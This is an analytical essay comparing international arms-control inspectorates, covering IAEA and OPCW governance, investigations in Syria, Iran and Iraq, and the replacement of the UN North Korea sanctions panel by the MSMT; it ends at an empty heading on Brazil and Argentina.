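An IAEA inspector who suspects undeclared uranium work wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. Those laboratories send some samples, labelled only with a code, to laboratories in member states, so the analysts there don't know which country they are testing. The agency's safeguards department compares the results with the state's declarations and asks the state to explain any discrepancies. If the explanation is poor, the director general decides what to tell the Board of Governors.

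The OPCW sends samples from a suspected attack to at least two laboratories in different countries, and its director-general reports to the Executive Council. Council members serve two-year terms, and TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported that member states would fill 21 of the 41 seats in November 2026.

The secretariats' control ends when the delegates vote, and the IAEA and OPCW have different voting rules. The IAEA Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority of votes cast, excluding abstentions. The OPCW council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The 19 governors who found Iran in breach in June 2025 made up 54 percent of the Board. The same share of the OPCW council would be 22 votes, six too few. The same evidence from equally independent inspectors could therefore lead to a declared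 violation at the IAEA but not at the OPCW.

Governments can also interfere before inspectors write a report. A state may refuse individual inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced ones. The agency protested but could not override the ban.

Governments also have leverage over an inspectorate because they fund it. In TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, says that members had not paid about 20 million euros of the year's contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget. She asked every division to pause its operational work from 1 December. Governments pay late for many reasons, including budget troubles at home, but the work stops in any case. According to Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026), the United States also halted its funding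 for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### Judging a country as a whole

For about twenty years the IAEA mostly checked the material that states declared, one facility at a time. In 1991 its inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme. Rockwood, in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, lists the decisions that followed. Between 1991 and 1993 the Board and the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, confirmed that the agency must check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

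The secretariat then began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole. It combined inspection results with satellite images, trade data and sometimes other governments' intelligence, and worked out how the country might obtain material for a bomb. It could then reduce routine visits where the risk was low. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor running on low-enriched uranium. If the agency was satisfied that the country had no hidden plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, it could inspect the reactor once a year instead of four times.

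The secretariat later called this the state-level concept. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency had tailor-made plans for 53 countries by 2014, all of which had accepted the Additional Protocol. The agency also needed to save effort, because in five years the amount of nuclear material under inspection had grown by 14 percent and inspectors had 136 more sites to cover.

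Objections began when the secretariat planned to extend the concept to every country with an inspection agreement. Hibbs (2012) reports in *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* that Russia called the approach discriminatory at a closed Board meeting in June 2012. That September, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa, Switzerland and others asked the secretariat to explain its plan. Iran, Cuba and Venezuela shared Russia's concerns.

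One objection was to the "state-specific factors" that the secretariat would use in its judgements. Some were technical, such as the kinds of nuclear plant a country had, but others, such as how well it had cooperated in the past, left more room for opinion. At a treaty meeting in April 2012, one European government proposed adding whether a country was a democracy as a factor, though the idea went no further. Russia wanted a full list of the factors.

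Russia also complained of double standards. *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs 2012) explains that South Korea had enriched uranium with a laser without telling the agency, yet avoided a finding of non-compliance in 2005. Some Western experts agreed with the complaint in principle. But many of them thought South Korea's lapses were minor compared with Iran's record of deception, and the case had little to do with the new concept.

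Moscow worried most about the agency's use of intelligence. The United States and its allies had supplied nearly all the intelligence pointing to military nuclear work in Iran. In the Carnegie Endowment's *The Politics of Safeguards* (2015), the Russian analyst Anton Khlopkov says that his own open-source files held more than the agency's 2011 report on Iran. He suspected that governments had passed on only what suited them. Even if every document was genuine, a biased selection could mislead the secretariat. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, adds that many of the senior staff who shaped the new methods had come from laboratories and agencies linked to the US government. But Russia had supplied intelligence too, about South Africa in the early 1990s and Iraq in 2002.

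Argentina and Brazil, which had not accepted the Additional Protocol, feared instead that the secretariat would use the concept to demand the access they had refused.

The underlying dispute was over who decides how to carry out inspections. The secretariat maintained that it alone had this authority. In 2002 it had told the Board about an earlier version of the approach, and the Board had "taken note", which implies neither approval nor disapproval. Russia now wanted the Board to approve any change.

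The General Conference asked the director general, Yukiya Amano, for a report. He produced 11 pages in August 2013, and Rockwood describes the reaction as "decidedly vitriolic". The secretariat then held six technical meetings with member states and issued a much longer document in August 2014. In it, the secretariat promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and that counting nuclear material would remain at the core of inspections.

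Russia tried to make such promises binding. On 24 September 2014, according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015), its delegate asked for an "objective and exhaustive" list of factors. He also wanted a rule that if the secretariat suspected undeclared activities in an uncooperative state without the Additional Protocol, it would have to describe its information to the Board for a decision and defend it in open discussion. Australia, Sweden, the United States and others resisted anything that went further than the secretariat's own assurances. The conference adopted a resolution by consensus. Arms Control Wonk's *Safeguards in Vienna* (2014) notes that the resolution highlighted five of those assurances, and the secretariat kept the concept.

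The evidence for bureaucratic drift is weak on substance. The Board had confirmed the duty to look for undeclared material long before 2012, and the General Conference had been urging the secretariat to use state-level approaches since 2006. The change was a needed adaptation, because continuing to count only declared material after the failure in Iraq would have put the agency's routine ahead of its purpose.

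The critics had a better case on procedure. The secretariat planned to apply the method much more widely before many members understood it, and it claimed the authority to make the final decision. Even Rockwood, defending work she had helped to do as the agency's safeguards lawyer, says that states saw a lack of transparency. *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, welcomed the states' resistance, as did other critics outside the agency.

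Hibbs links Russia's change of position to a tougher foreign policy under Vladimir Putin, and Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive inspection agreement of its own to worry about. Whatever its motives, its questions about intelligence deserved answers, and Russian experts kept asking them. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, published a study of the risk that these inspections would become politicized.

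The dispute fits the prediction that a divided group of states will struggle to restrain its agent. Russia and its supporters obtained two years of explanations and a set of written limits, but other states stopped them from giving the Board control over the method. The Board was also split on other matters. In the same month it defeated a Russian proposal to drop Syria's suspected nuclear activities from its agenda, but only 17 of its 35 members voted against the proposal, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails to Remove Syrian Nuclear Probe From UN Agenda* (2014).

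### How governments removed José Bustani

Dismissing an administrator proved easier than changing how a secretariat works. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In 2000 the member states unanimously gave him a second term, to run until May 2005. Early in 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall him, accusing him of mismanaging the organisation's money and staff and of taking ill-considered initiatives.

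Bustani had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have allowed OPCW inspectors into the country while the United States was considering war. He has said this was the real reason for the campaign against him, while American officials insisted the reason was his management. Both explanations could be true, because a government that already disliked his policy had more reason to look for faults in his accounts.

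The United States first asked the Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani. In March 2002, 17 members supported the motion, 5 opposed it and 18 abstained, leaving it 11 votes short of the required two thirds of all council members. Washington then called a special conference of all member states, which dismissed him in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The conference needed only two thirds of the votes cast for or against, and 87 percent were for dismissal. But the 48 states were slightly less than half of those taking part, so the motion would have failed under the council's rule.

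The United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget and had told members that its contribution was at risk. Some states may have abstained because they disliked the dismissal but feared for the organisation's finances.

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment complaints from the staff of many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. It found the accusations too vague and held that states could not end an administrator's fixed term whenever they liked. It reasoned that officials' independence protects the organisation as well as the officials. It awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in damages.

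By the time of the ruling, Bustani's successor had been in office for a year, and Bustani had not asked to return. The ruling gives later administrators a legal argument, but the compensation was trivial for the governments that had wanted him removed, and a group of states willing to pay a similar amount could remove another administrator in the same way.

Pressure of this kind doesn't always work. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA from 1997, contradicted American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2003. The United States opposed a third term for him in 2005, but found too little support and joined the other Board members in reappointing him. Neither case shows how often administrators soften a report to avoid such a fight, because there is no record of the report they would otherwise have written.

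### Seven years and out

The OPCW's member states also limit how long most staff may work there, normally to seven years in total. If staff arrive at a steady rate and all stay the full seven years, one seventh of them leave every year, and the average employee has served three and a half years.

The seven-year limit prevents officials from becoming entrenched and gives more nationalities a turn. But departing inspectors take much of what they have learned with them, which matters in a long investigation, where someone has to remember what a host said five years earlier. The limit may also weaken independence, because an inspector who will soon need another job may be reluctant to offend the government most likely to provide one. The organisation has made exceptions to keep scarce expertise. The IAEA also rotates many of its professional staff but has kept some for much longer, including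 Rockwood, who worked there from 1985 to 2013.

### Naming the attackers in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. UN inspectors, who were already in the country, confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW helped to remove and destroy. Chemical attacks continued, and governments set up a series of investigations.

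| Investigation | Active | Who created it | Could it name those responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations mission | 2013 | UN Secretary-General | No |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | From 2014 | OPCW director-general | No |
| UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015–2017 | UN Security Council | Yes |
| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team | From 2018 | Conference of OPCW member states | Yes |

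The Security Council, including Syria's ally Russia, voted unanimously in August 2015 to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism. A panel of three independent experts led it. In 2016 it blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks with chlorine and the Islamic State group for one with mustard agent. On 26 October 2017 it found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April, and Islamic State responsible for another attack with mustard agent.

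Two days before the report came out, Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate, arguing that the Council should read the report first. It vetoed two more proposals after the release, on 16 and 17 November, and the investigation ended.

Russia criticized the investigators for not going to Khan Shaykhun, which armed groups controlled, for taking no samples when they visited the airbase where the attack probably began, and for being unable to fully trace how some of the evidence had reached them. But the investigators had compared the chemical traces with material from Syria's declared stockpile and found a match. Syria and Russia were also partly responsible for the lack of better evidence, since neither made it easy to examine the base soon after the attack.

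The commissions in Korea and Vietnam gave their members a veto, but the three experts could reach a finding against Russia's ally without a Russian delegate's signature. Their independence protected the report they had already finished, but Russia could still use its veto in the Security Council to prevent another.

States that wanted more reports then turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. At a special conference in June 2018, they voted by 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that the convention gave the organisation no such power and that the decision encroached on the Security Council's role. The decision greatly expanded the secretariat's work, but it doesn't count as drift, because the member states ordered it by more than the required two-thirds majority.

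The new Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 and one on Saraqib in February 2018. In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights.

The most contested case was Douma, where an attack killed dozens of people on 7 April 2018. The Fact-Finding Mission reported in March 2019 that the evidence pointed to chlorine. Soon afterwards somebody leaked an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who thought the two gas cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Russia said the organisation had hidden evidence that cleared Syria. An inquiry ordered by the director-general concluded that Henderson and another former inspector had not had all the information. In January 2023 the identification team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped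 the cylinders, killing 43 people it could name.

Most of the published evidence supports the later finding, but the dispute showed that when one official signs the report, inspectors who disagree with it have no accepted way to publish their reasons. A commission that issues split reports lets dissenters publish theirs. An independent inspectorate could attach technical dissents to its reports, though the accused state would certainly quote them.

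Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites and archives to OPCW inspectors. This gives a rare chance to compare an inspectorate's earlier reports with what was there. The OPCW had reported for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OPCW teams, with the new government's help, found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, and that in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

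The secretariat had therefore been right to doubt Syria's declaration, but for more than a decade it could not find what was missing. The discovery is weaker evidence about who carried out particular attacks, though the more than 100,000 pages of documents Syria has handed over might settle some of those cases. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain welcomed the restoration of Syria's rights in the organisation and listed identifying the perpetrators among the remaining tasks.

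### The inspection nobody has requested

The challenge inspection is a stronger tool than any of these investigations, because any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory. The Executive Council has only 12 hours to gather the 31 votes needed to stop it, so the accused state cannot block it with only a minority's support. Yet no state requested one between 1997 and late 2026.

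States have accused others of breaking the convention. In November 2026, for example, Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals against Ukrainian troops, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain asked the OPCW to identify those responsible but did not ask for a challenge inspection. It had to request the identification because the 2018 decision gave the secretariat a standing mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria.

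This is partly because a challenge inspection can easily fail. The host can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, and managed access then limits what they see. Suppose a government is 70 percent sure that a site holds banned weapons, and the host has an even chance of hiding them in time. If inspectors never raise a false alarm, they will find nothing in 65 percent of such cases. The site would have held banned weapons in more than half of those, but the accused state could present the result as proof of its innocence.

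A state that requests an inspection may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and it risks being challenged in return. After a battlefield attack, inspecting one suspected store may not help much. The threat of an inspection could still deter some violations, but no state has requested one in nearly thirty years, so a government planning to cheat has little reason to fear it. The IAEA's equivalent, the special inspection, has hardly been more effective. The IAEA Board backed a request for one in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused.

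### Iran after the finding of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board found Iran non-compliant, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. Iranian officials said that the agency's report had given the attackers a pretext. They also accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, of bias and the agency of passing secrets to Israel. Grossi denied the charges and said publicly that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. This was consistent with the Board's finding, which concerned undeclared nuclear material and Iran's failure to explain it, but governments deciding whether to go to war may not have cared much about the distinction.

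Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation, and the inspectors left in early July. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps towards new inspections, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that a 2015 agreement had lifted. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution, noting that nobody had verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for more than five months (IAEA, 2025). The Board also praised the agency's "independent and impartial" work. Iran then declared the Cairo agreement void.

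War broke out again on 28 February 2026, and further strikes hit nuclear sites. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in twenty years. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

According to the agency's report of 13 November, inspectors had visited the power station at Bushehr in September but no other facility. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The agency's last estimate of the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, on the day the first attacks began, was 440.9 kilograms. By its usual measure, that would be enough for about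 ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. More than a year later, the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. The agency likewise reported what it could not establish but did not allege a new weapons programme.

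*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board meeting on 19 November. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that this blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Days earlier, a deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met.

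Trust has collapsed, if measured by whether the parties admit inspectors. The agency's design does not explain all of it. Iran had obstructed inspectors long before the attacks, and it may have material to hide. But a state that expects more air strikes also has an honest reason not to reveal where its uranium is, since the agency's reports go to the governments that bombed it. A commission of delegates that included an American would have had the same problem. One that included only states friendly to Iran might have kept more access, but the United States and Israel would hardly have believed its reports. The one plant that inspectors could visit in 2026 was built and fuelled by Russia, which has its own interest in keeping it running safely.

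Russia can also limit what follows from the agency's findings. Hibbs (2020) expected that how far the IAEA could press Iran would depend largely on relations between Washington and Moscow. The Board has since acted against Iran despite Russian opposition, but Russia could veto new measures in the Security Council.

Grossi proposed that inspectors return gradually, starting with technical steps that Iran might accept. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities. Without inspectors, the agency has to base such judgements largely on satellite images, which can show new construction but not the contents of a uranium canister.

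## Cases where both models inspected the same country

Differences between countries can make two equally good designs look unequal. Suppose commissions of delegates and independent inspectorates both catch 70 percent of violations in open countries and 20 percent in closed ones, and violations are equally common everywhere. If commissions do 80 percent of their inspections in closed countries, and inspectorates do 80 percent of theirs in open ones, the commissions will catch 30 percent of violations and the inspectorates 60 percent. Comparing two bodies in the same country avoids this problem, because both face the same terrain and much the same government.

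Comparing bodies within the same country still leaves other differences between them. In Iraq and North Korea, one body replaced another, and much changed in between. In Brazil and Argentina, two bodies have worked side by side since 1994, but they share equipment and often visit together, so neither works quite as it would alone. All of these bodies also mix features of the two models.

### Iraq, with borrowed inspectors and then with UN employees

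When the Gulf War ended in 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq was giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but Iraq refused to let American troops look for them. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, describes UN inspection as the compromise that kept the ceasefire from collapsing. The Security Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range of 150 kilometres or more.

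Despite its name, UNSCOM worked much like a single administrator. An executive chairman ran the inspections and reported to the Council. But governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors, and the staff did not have to sign the usual UN promise not to represent their home countries' interests. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees. Its executive chairman, Hans Blix, had to consult a group of commissioners before each quarterly report, but they could not veto it. Because a single chairman signed each body's reports, the Iraqi case mainly tests whether it matters if inspectors are lent by governments or employed by the UN.

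| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in Iraq | 1991 to 1998 | November 2002 to March 2003 |
| Inspectors | Mostly on loan from governments | UN employees |
| Who paid them | Mostly their own governments | The UN, out of Iraq's oil revenue |
| Intelligence | Came from governments, with some information going back | Came from governments, with nothing going back |
| What Iraq had | Large banned stocks at first, very little by the end | Missiles slightly over the range limit and some old chemical shells |

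Borrowing staff gave UNSCOM experts whom the UN could hardly have recruited. Few people know how to recognise a nerve-agent plant or the parts of a nuclear weapon, and most of those who do work for governments. The political scientist Alexander Thompson has pointed out that a body with many seconded staff may have greater resources than one that hires independently. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, wrote in an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that it was a special strength of the system that experienced weapons experts from outside the IAEA's inspection department led the inspections.

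The IAEA's experience in Iraq gives this some support. Its ordinary inspectors had visited Iraq before the war without detecting the secret work on uranium enrichment. After the war, the agency's director general set up a separate Action Team, which found that Iraq had pursued several enrichment methods and tried to extract plutonium. But the Action Team had far greater powers than the earlier inspectors, and Iraq had just lost a war, so expertise explains only part of the improvement.

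UNMOVIC trained its own inspectors, and some UNSCOM veterans complained that they lacked experience, but UNMOVIC still found a violation. In February 2003, outside experts convened by Blix concluded that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of the missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision before the war began. So an inspectorate can hire specialists for a particular question without filling its permanent staff with people on loan, at least when the question is as narrow as a missile's range.

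UNSCOM also depended on governments for intelligence. According to Tierney, it received information from the United States, Britain, France, Israel, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. It set up its own unit to analyse this material, over American objections. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane.

Iraq complained for eight years that the inspections were a cover for American espionage, and in 1998 and 1999 credible evidence emerged that this was partly true. American intelligence officers had gone into Iraq with the inspectors and planted listening devices that sent information to the CIA. The difference between inspecting and spying was not always clear, because UNSCOM had begun to intercept Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding things. But the Security Council had never authorised the United States to collect intelligence for itself. In December 1998 American and British aircraft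 bombed Iraq, and their targets included the security organisations that UNSCOM had been studying. Coe and Vaynman model this danger, that inspections may reveal enough to make an attack more attractive.

Blix tried to prevent a repetition by accepting intelligence but giving none in return. This protected Iraq's secrets better, though it may have given governments less reason to help. The CIA later acknowledged that it had not told the UN about 21 of the 105 sites it considered most worth inspecting. It may have withheld them for that reason or to protect its sources. The tips UNMOVIC did receive were of little use. Blix said that inspectors found anything at only three of the sites governments had suggested, and none of what they found was a weapon of mass destruction.

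#### How accurate the reports were

The American-led invasion of 2003 made it possible to check both bodies' work. The Iraq Survey Group, which the CIA's director put in charge of the search, had thousands of staff and could go anywhere. Tierney writes that it spent more in one year than UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the IAEA had spent in Iraq in twelve. It found no stockpiles, and he concludes that Iraq had disarmed by the spring of 2003 and probably much earlier. Ekéus puts the date at 1997, although he has an obvious interest in UNSCOM's reputation. The inspectors had not accounted for everything, since American troops later found about 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs, mostly corroded ones from before 1991.

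UNSCOM's last big report, in January 1999, listed weapons and ingredients that Iraq had not proved it had destroyed. Most of them had been gone since 1991, when Iraq secretly destroyed much of its arsenal without keeping reliable records. The report was right that evidence was missing, but many governments read it as a list of hidden weapons. Blix's reports raised many of the same questions. Both bodies described what they had seen fairly accurately but were less successful at explaining what the gaps in their knowledge meant.

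The records of UNSCOM and UNMOVIC don't show which kind of staff was better at detecting violations. UNSCOM had large stocks to find, and found or confirmed the destruction of most of them. By the time UNMOVIC arrived there was hardly anything left, so its work mainly tested whether it would raise false alarms, and it did well. But it might have missed a well-hidden stockpile if there had been one.

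This also helps explain why UNMOVIC's findings didn't reassure Washington. Suppose a government was 90 percent sure that Iraq had hidden stocks, and thought UNMOVIC had an even chance of finding them in four months. After the inspectors found none, it should still have been about 82 percent sure. The inspectors would have needed more time, or a better reputation for finding hidden stocks, to change the government's mind.

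#### Pressure over two words

In early 2003 the United States wanted the inspectors to report that Iraq was in "material breach" of the Council's resolutions, because this would help persuade other Council members to authorise a war. UNMOVIC and the IAEA both resisted the pressure, but they also declined to say that Iraq had fully complied. Some American officials concluded that Blix was biased or even a liar.

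Tierney argues that Blix was doing what his employer had asked. He worked for the Security Council as a whole, which could give him new orders only with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the United States could not instruct him alone. The same rule had earlier protected UNSCOM from Russia and France, which complained in 1998 that its inspectors were too aggressive. In 1995, UNSCOM was able to create a unit to investigate concealment despite Russian opposition because the Council could not agree to stop it.

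On this account, the Council's divisions protected both bodies, and this mattered more than the fact that UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees. Tierney also rejects the charge of bureaucratic drift, since the inspectors mostly kept to the 1991 mandate while the governments changed their minds about it. But his argument is strongest for formal orders. Scott Ritter, who led the concealment unit, resigned in August 1998 and accused the American government of pressing UNSCOM to call off surprise inspections. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, insisted the decisions were his own. The listening devices are a clearer problem for the argument, because a government could use UNSCOM's staff even if it couldn't change their orders. Tierney acknowledges that the devices show the limits of studying only formal authority.

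It is hard to say how much UNMOVIC's stricter hiring improved trust. The Council created UNMOVIC partly to answer Iraq's complaints, yet Iraq kept it out for almost three years. Iraq admitted the inspectors in November 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade, and that threat probably influenced Iraq more than the change in hiring did. The earlier inspectors had benefited from strong support in the Council, but that support had largely disappeared by 1998. Either kind of staff would probably have found Iraq easier to inspect under the conditions of early 2003, but accurate reporting could not have stopped the war.

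### North Korea, before and after the Russian veto

No international body has been able to check sanctions from inside North Korea. The UN Panel of Experts, which the Security Council created in 2009, instead studied ships, shipments, bank accounts and weapons that turned up elsewhere. The Secretary-General appointed its members, eight in its later years, as individual experts. But by custom China, Russia, the United States and South Korea each had a national on the Panel, and its members tried to agree on its reports. In practice, it resembled a commission of delegates more than its name suggests.

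In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, and the Panel closed at the end of April. That October eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue its work. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The MSMT is closer than the Panel was to a pure commission of delegates, but none of its members wants to protect the accused.

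| | Panel of Experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight experts, including one Chinese and one Russian | Eleven governments, without China or Russia |
| Reports | 20 from 2010 to 2024 | 3 by the end of October 2026 |
| Subject of each report | The sanctions as a whole | One kind of violation |
| Main evidence | Replies from governments, open sources and the Panel's own inquiries | Members' intelligence and open sources |
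| Authority | A mandate from the Security Council | An agreement among the members |

The Panel had begun to investigate North Korean arms shipments to Russia before the veto. MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) asserts that Russia closed the Panel to prevent scrutiny of these shipments. Russia said that the Panel had lost its usefulness and that the sanctions themselves needed a time limit. The timing makes the MSMT's explanation plausible, though the MSMT's members are Russia's opponents in the war in Ukraine. The Panel's design left it vulnerable because its mandate needed regular renewal, which any permanent member of the Council could block with a single vote.

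#### Fewer subjects, more names

The MSMT published reports in May 2025, October 2025 and September 2026. Three reports in two years is about the Panel's average rate over its whole life, but in its later years the Panel reported twice a year, and each report covered many kinds of violation. The MSMT has dealt in turn with military cooperation with Russia, computer crime and workers abroad, which leaves other subjects without regular coverage. In June 2026 a human rights group in Seoul reported that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The lack of monitoring may have contributed, but so may North Korea's better relations with Russia.

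The MSMT's reports are more open about China and Russia than the Panel's were. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) says that the two governments had used their places on the Panel, and their vetoes in the UN committee above it, to keep violations by their own citizens and companies out of public reports. In 2011, for example, China blocked a whole report from being published, though it then leaked. 38 North expected the MSMT to be more open, but warned that some members might go easy on China to protect their trade.

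MSMT's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), suggests that this fear was exaggerated, at least on labour. It estimates that China hosts 20,000 to 70,000 North Korean workers and Russia 15,000 to 30,000, although the Council had required every country to send such workers home by 2019. It also names a Russian region where North Korean workers build military drones. The ranges are wide, which is a strength if the evidence didn't support narrower ones. But the report can't show whether the team would be equally frank about a violation that embarrassed one of its own members.

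#### Whose evidence it is

The greatest weakness of the MSMT's reports is their sourcing. In the first one, eleven of the opening 28 paragraphs start with "According to an MSMT participating state", without naming the state. A reader can't tell whether several governments reached the same conclusion separately or all relied on one government's satellites, in which case eleven governments' signatures are hardly better evidence than one.

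The ammunition figures illustrate the problem. An unnamed member said that Russian ships had carried up to 9 million rounds from North Korea in 2024. The report also cited the Open Source Centre, a British research organisation, which estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. The second figure is lower even though it covers a longer period, perhaps partly because it includes fewer kinds of ammunition. In March 2026 the centre published a figure of 8 to 11 million since mid-2023, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Outside researchers thus supported the claim of very large deliveries, but not the exact number for 2024.

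Other claims in the report rest on firmer evidence. Conflict Armament Research, another British organisation, examined missile debris in Ukraine and identified it as North Korean from its bolt pattern, steering parts and Korean lettering. Three members of the UN Panel also visited Ukraine in April 2024, in the Panel's last weeks, and traced the missile that struck Kharkiv that January to North Korea. They reported this to the sanctions committee even though it implicated Russia. The Panel's Russian member therefore didn't prevent every finding against Moscow, and the experts' evidence here was stronger than an anonymous government source can offer.

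By its third report, the MSMT had changed its procedure, giving 35 countries advance notice of what it planned to say about them and including replies that contained new information. This partly replaces the criticism that Russian and Chinese experts used to provide inside the Panel. 38 North quotes the view that such criticism "made the final consensus more powerful", even if it was often inconvenient. A written reply from an accused government is a weaker safeguard, because the MSMT decides what to do with it.

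#### Who listened

North Korea rejected the new body at once. In January 2026 it called the team's activities illegal and unconnected with the UN, according to ThePrint's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). In responding to the third report, its foreign ministry disputed the law more than the facts. The ministry defended the country's cooperation with other countries as a legitimate right, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026).

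Members of the MSMT have acted on its work. In October 2026 the United States, Australia and the European Union imposed new sanctions on people and organisations involved in North Korea's labour, computer crime and cooperation with Russia. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *北朝鮮制裁で11か国とEUが共同声明 国連の監視役なき後のMSMT報告受け、米豪EUが指定* that the governments said they based these measures on the MSMT's reports, and adds that American sanctions can't directly stop business inside Russia or China. North Korea called the governments' joint statement a "strategic failure" three days later (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

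Governments outside the coalition are harder to convince. Security Council Report says some Council members seem to think the MSMT has less authority than a body the Council created, and suggests that the MSMT could admit more countries and explain its methods. The MSMT's members evidently see the same problem. In September 2026 MSMT governments urged the Council to restore the Panel to its former strength and structure, even though China and Russia would regain their seats. They may have valued the Panel's wider acceptance more than their new freedom to publish.

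The two bodies also worked in different circumstances. North Korea and Russia signed a defence treaty in June 2024, and North Korea sent more than 11,000 soldiers to Russia later that year, so the MSMT had more to find and its members had stronger reasons to publicise it. The Panel might have reported on some of the same events if it had survived. Its consensus reports would probably have included less about Russia, but other governments would have found a statement approved by a Russian expert much harder to dismiss.

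### Brazil and Argentina, with both at once

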